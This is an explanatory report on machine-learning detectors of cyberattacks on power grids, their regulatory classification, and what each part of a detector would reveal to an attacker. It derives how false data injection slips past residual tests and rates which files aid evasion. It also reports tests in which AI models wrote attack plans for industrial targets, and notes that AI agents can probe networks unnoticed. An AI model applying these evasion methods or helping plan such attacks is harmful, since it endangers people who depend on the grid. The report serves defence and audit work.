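# Security and Auditing of AI That Detects Cyberattacks on Power Grids

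## How AI detects cyberattacks on a power grid

Detecting a cyberattack on a power grid means noticing that someone is tampering with the computers, communications or measurements used to run it. Grid companies have long relied on fixed rules and statistical tests for this. Some now also use machine-learning software, which learns from past data what normal operation looks like, reads new data as it arrives, and raises an alert when the data suggest a cyberattack. In this report, *detector* means software of this kind.

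Electricity is critical infrastructure because a serious failure endangers many people at once. This also makes a grid's attack detector worth attacking. Anyone who knows exactly what the detector looks for can work out what it will miss, but a regulator who knows nothing about it has to take its maker's word that it works. Companies that publish research on attacks face a similar problem. *CRASHOVERRIDE*, an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos of malware that cut power in Ukraine, opens with the need to inform the public without "empowering adversaries with feedback on how they are being detected". How an outsider can check a detector without making it easier to defeat depends largely on what data the detector uses and what it is meant to catch.

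### From the substation to the control room

Power plants feed electricity into high-voltage transmission lines, which carry it over long distances to lower-voltage distribution networks that deliver it to customers. Substations along the way change the voltage. They also contain circuit breakers, which, like those in a house, cut the current through a line when opened and restore it when closed. Substation meters measure voltages and power flows. A small industrial computer called a remote terminal unit (RTU) gathers the readings, sends them to a control centre, and relays the centre's commands to the substation equipment. Engineers call this system supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA). It is one kind of operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment.

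Operators staff the control centre around the clock. They balance supply against demand, respond to faults and plan with neighbouring utilities. They rely on a stream of readings, all slightly wrong and a few badly wrong, so software combines the readings to infer the grid's actual condition. This calculation is called state estimation. Operators then use the result for contingency analysis, which predicts what would happen if a particular generator broke down. They may raise the output of another generator in advance to prevent a blackout.

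An attacker who gets into these systems can send commands, most obviously to open breakers. The attacker can also wreck the RTUs and communication links, which leaves the control centre unable to see or command the substation. A subtler attack, called false data injection, leaves everything running but alters the measurements. Operators or their software then act on false information about the grid and may cause the damage themselves while following correct procedure.

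### State estimation and false data injection

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, start from the standard linear model:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the list of unknown quantities that describe the grid's condition (in this model, usually voltage angles at different points), and e is the list of measurement errors. The matrix H describes how each reading depends on each unknown. Engineers derive it from the grid's layout and the impedance of its lines. The linear form is an approximation known as the DC power flow model. The fuller AC model is nonlinear, takes more computation and does not always converge on an answer.

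A grid normally has more meters than unknowns, so no single x fits all the noisy readings exactly. The control centre takes the x that fits best in the least-squares sense:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The matrix W gives more weight to the more precise meters. If all the meters are equally precise, it drops out.

The software also uses the spare readings to check for bad data. It calculates what the meters should have read if the estimate were right, Hx̂, and subtracts this from the actual readings, z. The difference, z − Hx̂, is the residual. If its length ‖z − Hx̂‖ exceeds a threshold τ, the software reports bad data. Engineers choose τ based on the false-alarm rate they will accept, which is the share of normal events that the test wrongly flags. When meter errors follow a normal distribution, they can calculate τ from a chi-squared distribution, because the squared length of the residual, divided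 by the errors' variance, follows that distribution with one degree of freedom per spare reading.

A toy grid with three equally precise meters and one unknown, x, whose true value is 1, can show the test both working and failing. Let H = (1, 1, 2), so the first two meters read x directly and the third reads 2x. The least-squares estimate of x is then (z₁ + z₂ + 2z₃)/6.

| Readings | Estimate of x | Residual | Length of residual |
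|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 2), the true values | 1 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1, 2.6), one reading altered | 1.2 | (−0.2, −0.2, 0.2) | about 0.35 |
| (1.2, 1.2, 2.4), all three altered | 1.2 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

Altering only the third reading raises the estimate to 1.2 but makes the readings inconsistent with one another. If each meter has a standard error of 0.1 and the company accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is about 0.24, and a residual of 0.35 exceeds it. The software can also identify the altered reading by dividing each meter's residual by the amount that residual normally varies. The result is largest for the third meter, and removing that meter returns the estimate to 1.

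The readings in the last row produce the same wrong estimate with a residual of zero. Untampered meters would send the same readings if x were 1.2, so no test that uses only these three readings and H can detect the tampering.

Liu and colleagues proved the general version. Suppose the attacker adds to the readings a list of changes a that equals Hc, for some c. (In the toy grid, c is 0.2 and the changes are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4.) The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

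z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual. If the honest readings would have passed the test, so do the false ones, and c can be as large as the attacker likes. The engineers who designed the test had assumed that bad measurements disagree with good ones. That is reasonable for broken meters. It fails against someone who knows how the meters ought to agree.

The proof assumes the attacker knows H and controls every meter whose reading has to change. In the toy grid that means all of them, but in a real grid each unknown affects only some of the meters. When Liu and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters, an attacker needed to compromise only 10 meters in most cases to put a chosen error into one unknown.

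How much this matters in practice is less clear. The 2009 paper raised the possibility of "catastrophic impacts", but the journal version under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), is more guarded. It restricts the claim to the DC model, which loses accuracy on large grids. It also notes that maintenance and outages often change a grid's layout, that normally only the control centre has the current layout, and that experienced operators may notice something wrong.

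Still, the theorem explains much of the appeal of learned detectors. If the readings at one moment cannot expose the attack, a detector needs other evidence, such as how the same quantities moved over the past few minutes, what they usually are at that hour, and whether an unknown user or device has been active on the network. A sudden jump in x from 1 to 1.2 may satisfy the physics and still be unusual compared with a year of records. Writing rules by hand for every such anomaly would be impractical, but a model can learn to recognize them from the records. Its judgement is statistical and not guaranteed to be right, and an attacker can try to shape false data so that the model also classifies it as normal.

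### Attacks on real grids

In the best-documented attacks on power systems, the intruders did not bother with any of this. They used simpler methods.

The first known cyberattack to disrupt a grid took place in Ukraine on 23 December 2015. According to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, intruders struck three regional distribution companies within 30 minutes of one another and opened breakers by remote control. About 225,000 customers lost power. The intruders used remote-access tools and control software, and the companies believe the intruders had obtained legitimate credentials beforehand. They then wiped computers and corrupted the devices that connect substation equipment to the network. Dragos reports that the outage lasted more than six hours, until crews restored power manually, and that some locations had no automated control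 for more than a year. The US team relied on interviews, which largely agreed, but could not examine the technical evidence independently.

A year later, on 17 December 2016, malware cut power at a single transmission substation. CCDCOE's *Industroyer*, an entry in a NATO-affiliated centre's collection of cyber incidents, identifies the substation as Pivnichna, near Kyiv. The malware, known as both CRASHOVERRIDE and Industroyer, automated much of what attackers had done by hand in 2015. It could send commands in the grid's own protocols, so there was no single software flaw to patch. Dragos called it the first malware framework designed to attack electric grids, but thought that even using it at many sites at once would cause outages of only hours or perhaps a few days. The US Department of Justice has charged officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over the attacks in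 both years.

The most recent well-documented case occurred in Poland on 29 December 2025. During snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, describes the attacks as purely destructive. The attackers damaged RTUs at the wind and solar farms, and the grid operators lost contact with the sites, but the farms kept generating power. CERT Polska calculated that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped supplying power. At the heat and power plant, security software on the plant operator's computers detected and blocked the destructive program.

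A second, smaller plant fared worse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how the intruder stopped the steam turbine and water treatment system at this plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Operators recovered quickly enough that customers lost neither heat nor electricity. Maintenance was under way at the time, so the company blamed its contractor's engineers and reported the event for information only. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the others that day. The investigation took more than three months, and CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) announced the results in August. The intruder had come in from a wind farm, across a private mobile data network that the grid operator used to communicate with its sites, a route that nobody had observed in a real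 attack before.

Investigators disagree about who carried out the attack. CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure overlapped with that of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which is reportedly linked to Russia's FSB security service (The Hacker News, 2026). The security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to a different group.

The evidence that false data injection threatens grids comes mainly from proofs and simulations, while the attacks that officials have documented involved stolen or default passwords, ordinary commands and wrecked equipment. A detector that caught only false data injection would have been of little use against the attacks in Ukraine or Poland.

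### What detectors read

Grid detectors belong to two families. One reads network traffic and the other reads physical measurements.

A network detector examines the messages that pass between computers and devices, including which ones communicate, in which protocol, how often, and with what kind of command. Traffic on an OT network is fairly repetitive because the same control centre polls the same RTUs all day, so an unfamiliar connection stands out more than it would in an office. At the smaller Polish heat plant, the intruder left traces in traffic logs well before the turbine stopped on 29 December. According to CERT Polska's reconstruction, the intruder began scanning the private mobile network on 18 December, scanned the plant's own network on 21 December, and connected to three industrial controllers on 25 December. A detector on the plant's network could have given the company about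 a week's warning. CERT Polska later recommended, among other measures, monitoring the link to the mobile network for departures from its expected traffic.

Network detectors are less effective when an intruder's activity resembles an employee's. In the 2015 attack in Ukraine, the attackers used the kind of remote-access tools that companies use legitimately, so a detector would have had to detect unusual timing or sequences of commands. False data is even harder to detect, because a message carrying the reading 1.2 looks much like one carrying the reading 1, and if the attacker altered the value inside the meter, there may be no unusual connection to find. Alerts from network detectors normally go to security analysts, who can recognize a suspicious login but may not know what a given breaker does.

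A physical detector reads measurements such as voltage, current and frequency. One common design is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Engineers train it on normal data, so it rebuilds normal signals well and abnormal ones poorly. *How AI Can Protect the Electric Grid*, a Tech Briefs interview about a detector from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, explains that the reconstruction error, the gap between the actual signal and the rebuilt one, reveals an anomaly.

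Like the residual test, the autoencoder compares a reading with an expected value and raises an alarm when the gap is too large, but it derives the expected value from past data rather than the physics of the grid. *Cyber-Physical Data Fusion & Threat Detection with LSTM-Based Autoencoders in the Grid*, by Fragkos, Blakely and colleagues, uses a type of network that keeps a memory of earlier inputs. This lets it use the order of readings, which is the sort of information the toy example lacked, as well as their values.

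Physical detectors miss activity that has not yet affected the grid's physical measurements. Scanning, password theft and a week of quiet preparation do not change voltage or frequency. The destruction at the Polish wind farms did not affect generation, so a detector that monitored only electrical output would have missed it. The cause of an abnormal measurement can also be hard to determine. A stopped turbine looks the same whether an intruder or a contractor stopped it. Alerts from these detectors are mainly useful to control-room operators, who can judge whether the grid is operating normally but are not trained to hunt for intruders.

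The volume of data is also a problem. Some grid sensors report 60 times a second, or about 5.2 million times a day. If a detector judged each report separately and wrongly flagged one in a million, a single sensor would produce about five false alarms a day. Operators who get too many false alarms will raise the alarm threshold, which increases the miss rate, the share of attacks that go undetected.

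The obvious remedy is to read both kinds of data, as Sandia's detector, griDNA, does. *R&D 100 finalist* (Buntz, 2025) reports that griDNA combines measurements taken 60 times a second with intermittent data about network activity, and looks for cyber, physical and blended anomalies. Shamina Hossain-McKenzie, who leads the project, told R&D World that many existing products "still look only at cyber data". The Department of Energy's *Research Aims to Improve Detection and Prevention of Stealthy Cyber-Physical Attacks* describes another project, in which Sandia researchers are designing a network detector for solar and wind equipment. They are pairing it with digital twins, virtual copies of the equipment, to catch false data injection among other things. A combined detector could have linked the Christmas Day connections to controllers at the Polish plant with the stopped turbine four days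 later, but someone would still have had to decide whether to send the alert to the analyst or the operator.

### AI on both sides in 2026

Attackers have begun to use AI as well, so far mostly to save effort. CERT Polska concluded that a large language model probably wrote much of the program that destroyed files at the Polish manufacturing company. The program's method seemed meant to be fast but was slower than simply overwriting the files. In August 2026 US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device that is common in critical infrastructure and was involved in a series of attacks on American water systems. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026), an Axios article that covered the warning, also relayed a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers had forced a British power plant to shut down for four days, without affecting the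 wider supply. The experts Sabin interviewed thought AI cuts the time and expertise needed to understand unfamiliar industrial equipment, which used to be a real obstacle, but did not think it had changed how attackers break in.

The security company Frenos gave 10 AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to put together complete attack plans, in 2,520 attempts. Three of the models succeeded about 90% of the time, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026). Three that Frenos regarded as frontier systems succeeded between 17.9% and 31.9% of the time, the best foreign open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) 36.2%, and the best American open-weight model 5.2%. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot work out why the top three did so much better. The test covered only planning, not carrying out attacks, and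 Frenos sells security to the companies that such results alarm. However, its researchers used a fairly simple setup to guide the models, and a better one would probably have raised the scores. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin said that AI agents can already explore a network without necessarily setting off alerts, which may matter more for the design of detectors than the success rates.

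Much of the AI that defenders use to read grid data is still being tested. Sandia National Laboratories' *Protecting the grid with artificial intelligence* describes how Sandia connected several small computers running its detector to a Public Service Company of New Mexico test site, which Buntz identifies as the utility's Prosperity solar installation. The detector can also run on existing grid devices, which T&D World's *Sandia National Laboratories’ Research Team Develop AI Algorithms to Detect Physical Issues* (2025) presents as a way to protect older equipment.

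State Grid of China has piloted a system that uses large language models to sort through tens of thousands of security alerts a day, reconstruct attacks from logs, and write and deploy firewall rules. ChinaTechNews' *State Grid Tech Arm Deploys AI-Driven Cyber Defense System* (2026) reports that the average investigation now takes 10 minutes, down from about an hour, and that manual work on firewalls has fallen by 90%. These figures measure labour saved but not how many attacks the system would miss, which is what an outsider would most want to know.

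Researchers are also studying the detectors' weaknesses. Saman Zonouz, who leads a laboratory at Georgia Tech, called AI "both a shield and a target for the grid" in the university's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026). His laboratory has combined AI with knowledge of power-system operations to detect attacks in near real time, and has shown in several studies that manipulated data can fool AI systems.

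Regulation will probably put many more traffic-monitoring detectors into service. In 2025 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved NERC's *CIP-015-1*, a standard for monitoring traffic inside the networks that control the high-voltage grid. It is meant to catch intruders who have already crossed the network boundary, where older rules concentrated. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that the standard covers all control systems that regulators class as high-impact, and medium-impact ones with external network connections. Its stated purpose is to make anomalous activity more likely to be detected, which a company could pursue with or without machine learning. The duties begin in about 2028 for some companies, and Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems* notes that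 many others have until about 2030. In the European Union, a company that chooses machine learning for this job also has to work out whether the AI Act treats its detector as a safety component.

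## Deciding whether a detector is a regulated safety component

Apart from its bans, the AI Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk AI systems. The maker of a high-risk detector must document how it works, test it, and give supervisors evidence that it meets the law, while makers of other detectors have few duties under the Act. Classification therefore affects how much information outsiders can demand about a detector and how much sensitive documentation about it exists.

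Makers, which the Act calls providers, classify their own systems. The Act calls the organisation that uses a system the deployer, and for a grid detector this is normally the grid company. A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, can check the provider's reasoning.

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, and a grid detector is much more likely to qualify this way. Point 2 of the annex lists AI systems that providers intend as safety components in running critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply. The hard part for a detector that helps run a power grid is deciding whether it is a safety component.

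### The legal test

Article 3(14) defines the term, in wording that lawmakers revised in July 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a safety component is a part of a product or AI system that meets either of two conditions:

- It fulfils a safety function, meaning that its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.
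- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

Lawmakers added the explanation of "safety function" because they thought the old text was too vague and could classify too many systems as high-risk. The old text already included the condition about failure.

The same regulation added three paragraphs to Article 6, two of which matter for detectors. Paragraph 1a excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Paragraph 1b overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. Neither paragraph mentions cybersecurity.

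The exclusion for cybersecurity is in the Act's preamble. Under *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, published on ai-act-law.eu, components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components. The recital also describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly than Article 3(14) does, as components that *directly* protect people, property or the physical integrity of the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. One of its examples is a fire alarm system in a data centre, whose servers can run without it.

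These texts conflict if a detector serves only cybersecurity but its failure would endanger people. Recital 55 excludes it, while the failure condition and paragraph 1b seem to include it. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law but do not let them override its articles, which favours including the detector. But Annex III covers only systems that the provider *intends* as safety components, so a provider could argue that a dangerous failure is not enough to bring the detector under it. The July amendments did not resolve this, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

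### The Commission's draft examples

For now, the most detailed guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines will not be binding even when final. The consultation on the draft was extended from 23 June to 23 July (European Commission, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*). The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by late November 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists none among that month's developments. The draft also predates the July amendments, so its reasoning may change in the final version.

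McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, explains that under the draft a detector is high-risk only if its deployer is a "critical entity", an organisation that a national government has designated as essential under a separate EU directive. The same detector could therefore be high-risk at a transmission company but not at a small wind farm. In Poland, the intruder who stopped the heat plant's turbine came in through a wind farm, so this condition could exclude some of the sites where detection matters most. Deployers need not tell a provider that they are critical entities. They can instead require high-risk compliance in their procurement documents, which keeps the designation confidential but may leave the provider unsure of the deployer's status.

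The draft lists six kinds of safety function, including monitoring and detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm. A detector can therefore qualify as a safety component without taking any action itself. The electricity examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* make it harder to tell when one qualifies.

| AI system | High-risk? | Reason in the draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
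| Cameras, radar and drone control systems that guard a site's perimeter | Yes | Directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity |
| Anomaly detection in grid operating data, to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | None beyond the link to critical functions |
| Cybersecurity monitoring of grid communication networks | No | Serves only cybersecurity and works independently of the systems that control the grid |
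| Incident detection that warns the control centre of a likely outage | No | One precaution among several, and does not act by itself |
| Anomaly detection in grid operating data, for an operator to check or for later improvements | No | Only enriches human decision-making |
| Forecasts of grid imbalances | No | No direct link to potential harm |

The most sensible way to reconcile the two entries on anomaly detection is to ask what the operator does with the output. A detector supports a critical function if operators use its output to decide whether to shut something down, and not if engineers study the output later to improve the grid. However, the excluded entry also covers anomalies that an operator checks during operation, and it is hard to see how "enriching" a decision differs from "supporting" one.

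The draft excludes the incident detector partly because the grid has other protections and can operate safely without it. Yet a perimeter camera is also one protection among several. In the road-traffic examples, the Commission includes a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges, even though managing the bridge does not require it, and calls it "comparable to an emergency button".

In its general discussion of Annex III, the European Commission states that human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose falls within the annex, but two of the electricity exclusions rest partly on a human making the decision. The heating plant examples also exclude patrol robots because they can detect problems but cannot intervene, even though the draft's list of safety functions includes detection.

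For an attack detector, the weakest part of the draft is its treatment of errors. The Commission reasons that no outage results if the incident detector wrongly predicts one. This covers false alarms but not missed incidents, even though the purpose of a detector is to catch incidents. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that the draft does count misses for AI in regulated products, where a false negative that endangers people can make a system a safety component whatever its provider intended.

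### Classifying three detectors

Suppose that a designated critical entity in the electricity sector is considering three detectors.

A network-traffic monitor that looks for suspicious connections and alerts security analysts is probably not high-risk. This is the most certain of the "no" answers because the monitor closely matches the draft's excluded example, although the conflict between Recital 55 and paragraph 1b remains. Marketing could still weaken this conclusion, because under the draft a system's intended purpose includes what the provider promises in sales materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help if the rest of the presentation promotes a high-risk use. A provider that advertises its monitor as a way to prevent blackouts and protect the public would have trouble arguing that it serves only cybersecurity.

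A false-data detector that advises control-room operators is much harder to classify. An operator might overload a line after ignoring a correct warning, or cut power unnecessarily after believing a false one. The detector resembles the included example because its output supports decisions about grid stability. But a human checks the warning and the grid has other protections, as in the excluded examples. The provider could also argue that detecting false data is purely cybersecurity.

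A detector seems to be high-risk if operating procedures require staff to act on its warnings, and not high-risk if it only sends unusual readings to analysts for later investigation, though both classifications are uncertain. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that does only narrow or preparatory work, but McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to be of little use for infrastructure, because directly protecting the grid goes beyond such work. A provider that relies on the exemption must still document its assessment and register the system.

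Combining this detector with a network monitor would make the cybersecurity exclusion harder to claim, because the product would no longer be solely for cybersecurity. Selling the parts separately might not help. The Commission would assess linked systems as a whole if their joint output materially influences a decision, unless the parts are genuinely separable.

A detector that can disconnect a line or substation when it suspects an attack is very likely high-risk, because its purpose is to prevent physical harm and a malfunction could cut power even without an attack. A detector whose only protective action is to block network connections, like the State Grid of China system that writes and deploys firewall rules, is harder to classify. Its purpose may be solely cybersecurity, but if it blocked the link that carries commands to a substation, operators would lose control of the equipment.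 The draft excludes monitors that work independently of control systems, but this detector is not independent of them because it can block their commands.

A grid company could also change a detector's classification after buying it, for example by connecting an ordinary network monitor to its circuit breakers. The company would then take on the provider's duties. Under the July amendments, the original provider would have to supply technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The information about failure modes may reveal most of the attacks that the detector misses.

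### Whether the cybersecurity exclusion makes sense

Recital 55 does not explain why cybersecurity tools should be exempt, but the draft's example suggests the reason is that their failure does not directly cause physical harm. A monitor that only reads traffic cannot open a breaker when it fails. Its failure can lead to harm only if someone also attacks the grid and the attack gets past other defences.

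The problem is that most safety equipment does not directly cause harm when it fails, just as a broken fire alarm does not start a fire. Under the draft, a camera that detects an intruder climbing a substation fence is high-risk, while a network monitor that detects the same intruder logging in to the substation's controllers is not, even though the intruder may be able to do more damage through the controllers.

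The attack on the smaller Polish heat plant partly supports each side. If a monitor had missed the intruder's early connections, the company would have lost a real chance to keep the turbine running. But customers still had heat, so a missed alert alone need not lead to serious harm.

A stronger argument for the exclusion is that other laws already deal with cybersecurity. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, lists intrusion detection systems among the products that generally need an outside assessment before sale. Adding the AI Act's duties would duplicate some paperwork and might discourage grid companies from installing better detectors.

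However, the Cyber Resilience Act mainly covers whether the product itself is secure, for instance whether it has known exploitable vulnerabilities. A detector can meet those requirements and still miss most attacks. The AI Act imposes duties that address the particular ways trained models fail. The exclusion reasonably aims to avoid double regulation, but it removes those duties from the detectors that attackers have the most reason to study.

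### What high-risk status requires

Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence*, another law firm's guide, lists the main duties as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity. Supervisors can demand documents, data and sometimes source code.

Article 15 matters most for a detector's performance. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The obvious metrics for a detector are the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, but Article 15 does not set a maximum for either.

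Its cybersecurity provisions cover attacks specific to AI. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data or model, and against evasion, in which an attacker crafts an input so that the model misclassifies it. The provider must also address attacks on confidentiality, such as attempts to extract information about the model.

The AI Act's new Article 42(3) treats a high-risk system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if the system falls within the Cyber Resilience Act and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law. One condition is that the product's EU declaration of conformity, the maker's formal statement of compliance, demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires. An ordinary declaration about secure software would not be enough. The system must still meet the accuracy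 and robustness requirements separately. A grid company that builds a detector purely for its own use probably can't rely on Article 42(3), because the Cyber Resilience Act covers products that companies put on the market.

A high-risk label does not guarantee an independent check before the detector goes into service, because the AI Act lets providers of critical infrastructure systems assess their own compliance. Of the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors under the Act. The label gives supervisors much more to inspect, but an outsider might not inspect it until something has gone wrong.

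The duties for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027, after the July amendments moved the date from 2 August 2026. Lawmakers blamed delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that one standard, on quality management, has been published and the rest are still in development. Providers do not yet have an official standard for showing that a detector resists evasion.

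Many detectors could stay outside the rules for longer. The Act exempts systems on the market or in service before the start date until their design changes significantly, and providers can keep selling new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether retraining a detector on new grid data would count as a significant design change. If not, a detector installed in 2027 could run for years without meeting Article 15.

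### The US category of high-impact AI

The closest US federal category is "high-impact AI", which the White House Office of Management and Budget defined in memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on rights or safety. Under the memorandum, AI used for safety-critical functions of electrical grids is presumed to be high-impact unless an agency determines otherwise.

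This test depends on how heavily a decision relies on the AI. The false-data detector would plausibly qualify if operators relied mainly on its warnings when deciding whether to cut power, even though they make the final decision. The detector that disconnects lines by itself more clearly qualifies. A network monitor might qualify, but only if its alerts led fairly directly to decisions that affect safety.

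Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor its performance, train its operators and provide human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer can waive some of these requirements. The memorandum binds federal agencies, with an exception for national security systems, and applies to their suppliers only through contracts. It would apply to the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the high-voltage grid in the Pacific Northwest, but a private utility could install the same detector without doing any of the tests.

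## Working out what each part of a detector would tell an attacker

A grid company that wants outsiders to check its detector, or has to let them, first needs to know what it would be giving away. A detector consists of a trained model, the code that runs it, the data it was trained on, its settings, and a growing set of records and paperwork. Some of these would help an attacker get past the detector, while others would be of little use for that but would help someone attack the grid even if it had no detector. A company that marks everything confidential will probably hide too much from its auditors while protecting its most dangerous files no better than the rest.

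### Listing and rating the parts

A company can work through the parts in five steps.

1. List every part and everyone who holds a copy, including the supplier, the cloud host and maintenance contractors.
2. For each part, work out what an attacker could do with it that was impossible or harder before. Answer once for evading the detector and once for attacking the grid.
3. Subtract whatever the attacker could learn elsewhere. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, define the leak from an explanation this way: how well an attack works with the explanation, minus how well the same attacker does without it.
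4. Look for combinations. A feature list (the quantities that the model reads) may be fairly harmless alone, but with a month of recorded traffic it may be enough to train an imitation of the detector.
5. Estimate how long it would take to replace the part after a leak. Changing a threshold takes minutes and retraining a model perhaps weeks, but a company can't rearrange its substations because someone leaked a diagram.

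The table gives rough ratings, based on judgement, for a detector that reads both network traffic and physical measurements. Each rating assumes that the attacker gets only the part being rated.

| Part | Help in evading the detector | Help in attacking the grid | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | High | High | Shows what the detector treats as normal, and how the real grid operates |
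| Grid topology | High for false data injection, otherwise low | High | Shows which readings must agree, and which lines and substations matter most |
| Feature list | Medium | Low | Shows what the detector ignores |
| Source code | Medium | Low, unless it contains passwords or network addresses | Shows how the detector prepares its data, but not what it has learned |
| Model weights | High | Low to medium | Lets an attacker rehearse in private; some models also give away their training data |
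| Alert thresholds | Medium | Low | Shows how far an attacker can go, but is easy to change |
| Logs of past outputs | Medium to high | Medium | Shows what went unnoticed, and often names devices and incidents |
| Explanations | Low to high, depending on the kind | Low to medium | May show how to change a verdict, or which readings lay behind an alert |
| Test reports | High until the company fixes the weaknesses | Medium | Lists missed attacks, and may describe attacks that work on the equipment |
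| Technical documentation | As high as its most sensitive contents | As high as its most sensitive contents | Collects much of the above in one place |

Test reports are the hardest to handle because an honest one lists the attacks that the detector missed, which is the most useful information for both auditors and attackers. Technical documentation poses a similar problem because suppliers may be legally required to hand it over. Training data is dangerous partly because there is so much of it, and cybersecurity agencies of several allied countries have warned about gathering OT data in one place.

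Topology ranks above thresholds because knowing it can let an attacker change the estimate much more without raising an alarm. In the toy grid with three meters, the alarm threshold was about 0.24. If the honest readings contain no noise, an attacker who knows the threshold but controls only the third meter can raise its reading by about 0.4 without an alarm, which moves the estimate of x from 1 to about 1.13. An attacker who knows the matrix H and controls all three meters can move the estimate to any value without an alarm, and doesn't need to know the threshold.

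Outsiders often lack this knowledge of the grid. *Iterative Behavioral Identification for Covert Misappropriation Attacks* (2026) lists false data injection among the classical attacks that assume the attacker has a model of the physical system, and calls that assumption unrealistic for someone who has only broken into the network. According to *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023), most studies of attacks on smart-grid models assume the attacker has complete information about the power system and the model's inputs. The success rates in those studies therefore apply to an attacker who already has the files in the topology row.

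Tests on other kinds of tabular data (rows and columns, like a spreadsheet) also suggest that domain knowledge, such as which combinations of values are possible, matters a great deal. In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), attacks could succeed without the training data but not without domain knowledge. Training data still deserves a high rating for a grid detector, because an attacker would learn much of the domain knowledge from years of real measurements.

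### How much an attacker already knows

Security researchers classify attackers as white-box, grey-box or black-box by how much they know about a model. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. A grey-box attacker is anywhere in between, and might know the feature list but not the weights. The same terms describe the access a company gives an auditor, and therefore what an attacker would gain by breaking into the auditor's computers.

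*Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez Collado, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, treats white-box access as the worst case, typically involving an insider, and grey-box access as more common in practice. It recommends testing against white-box, grey-box and black-box attacks, because a company should not count on its code staying secret.

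Terms like "black-box" are too coarse for rating individual parts of a detector. Oksuz and colleagues note that researchers use "black-box" both for a service that returns only a label and for one that returns a detailed explanation with every answer, although the second may be far easier to copy. They recommend stating separately what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows about the model, what the model returns, how the attacker gets explanations, what other data the attacker has, and how many queries the attacker can make. For a grid detector, it makes sense to add what the attacker knows about the grid. A control-room engineer may know the grid's topology well but nothing about the detector, while the supplier's programmers may know the detector but nothing about the topology.

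Black-box access to a grid detector is also harder to get than much of the research assumes. A detector in a control centre sends its alerts to staff, so an outsider who feeds it suspicious traffic gets no reply and may get caught. To see the answers, an attacker would have to buy or steal a copy of the product, break into the system that stores the alerts, or watch how the staff react. Much of the research assumes an online service that answers anyone who sends it a query. An auditor with a test account does have that kind of access.

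### Copying the detector

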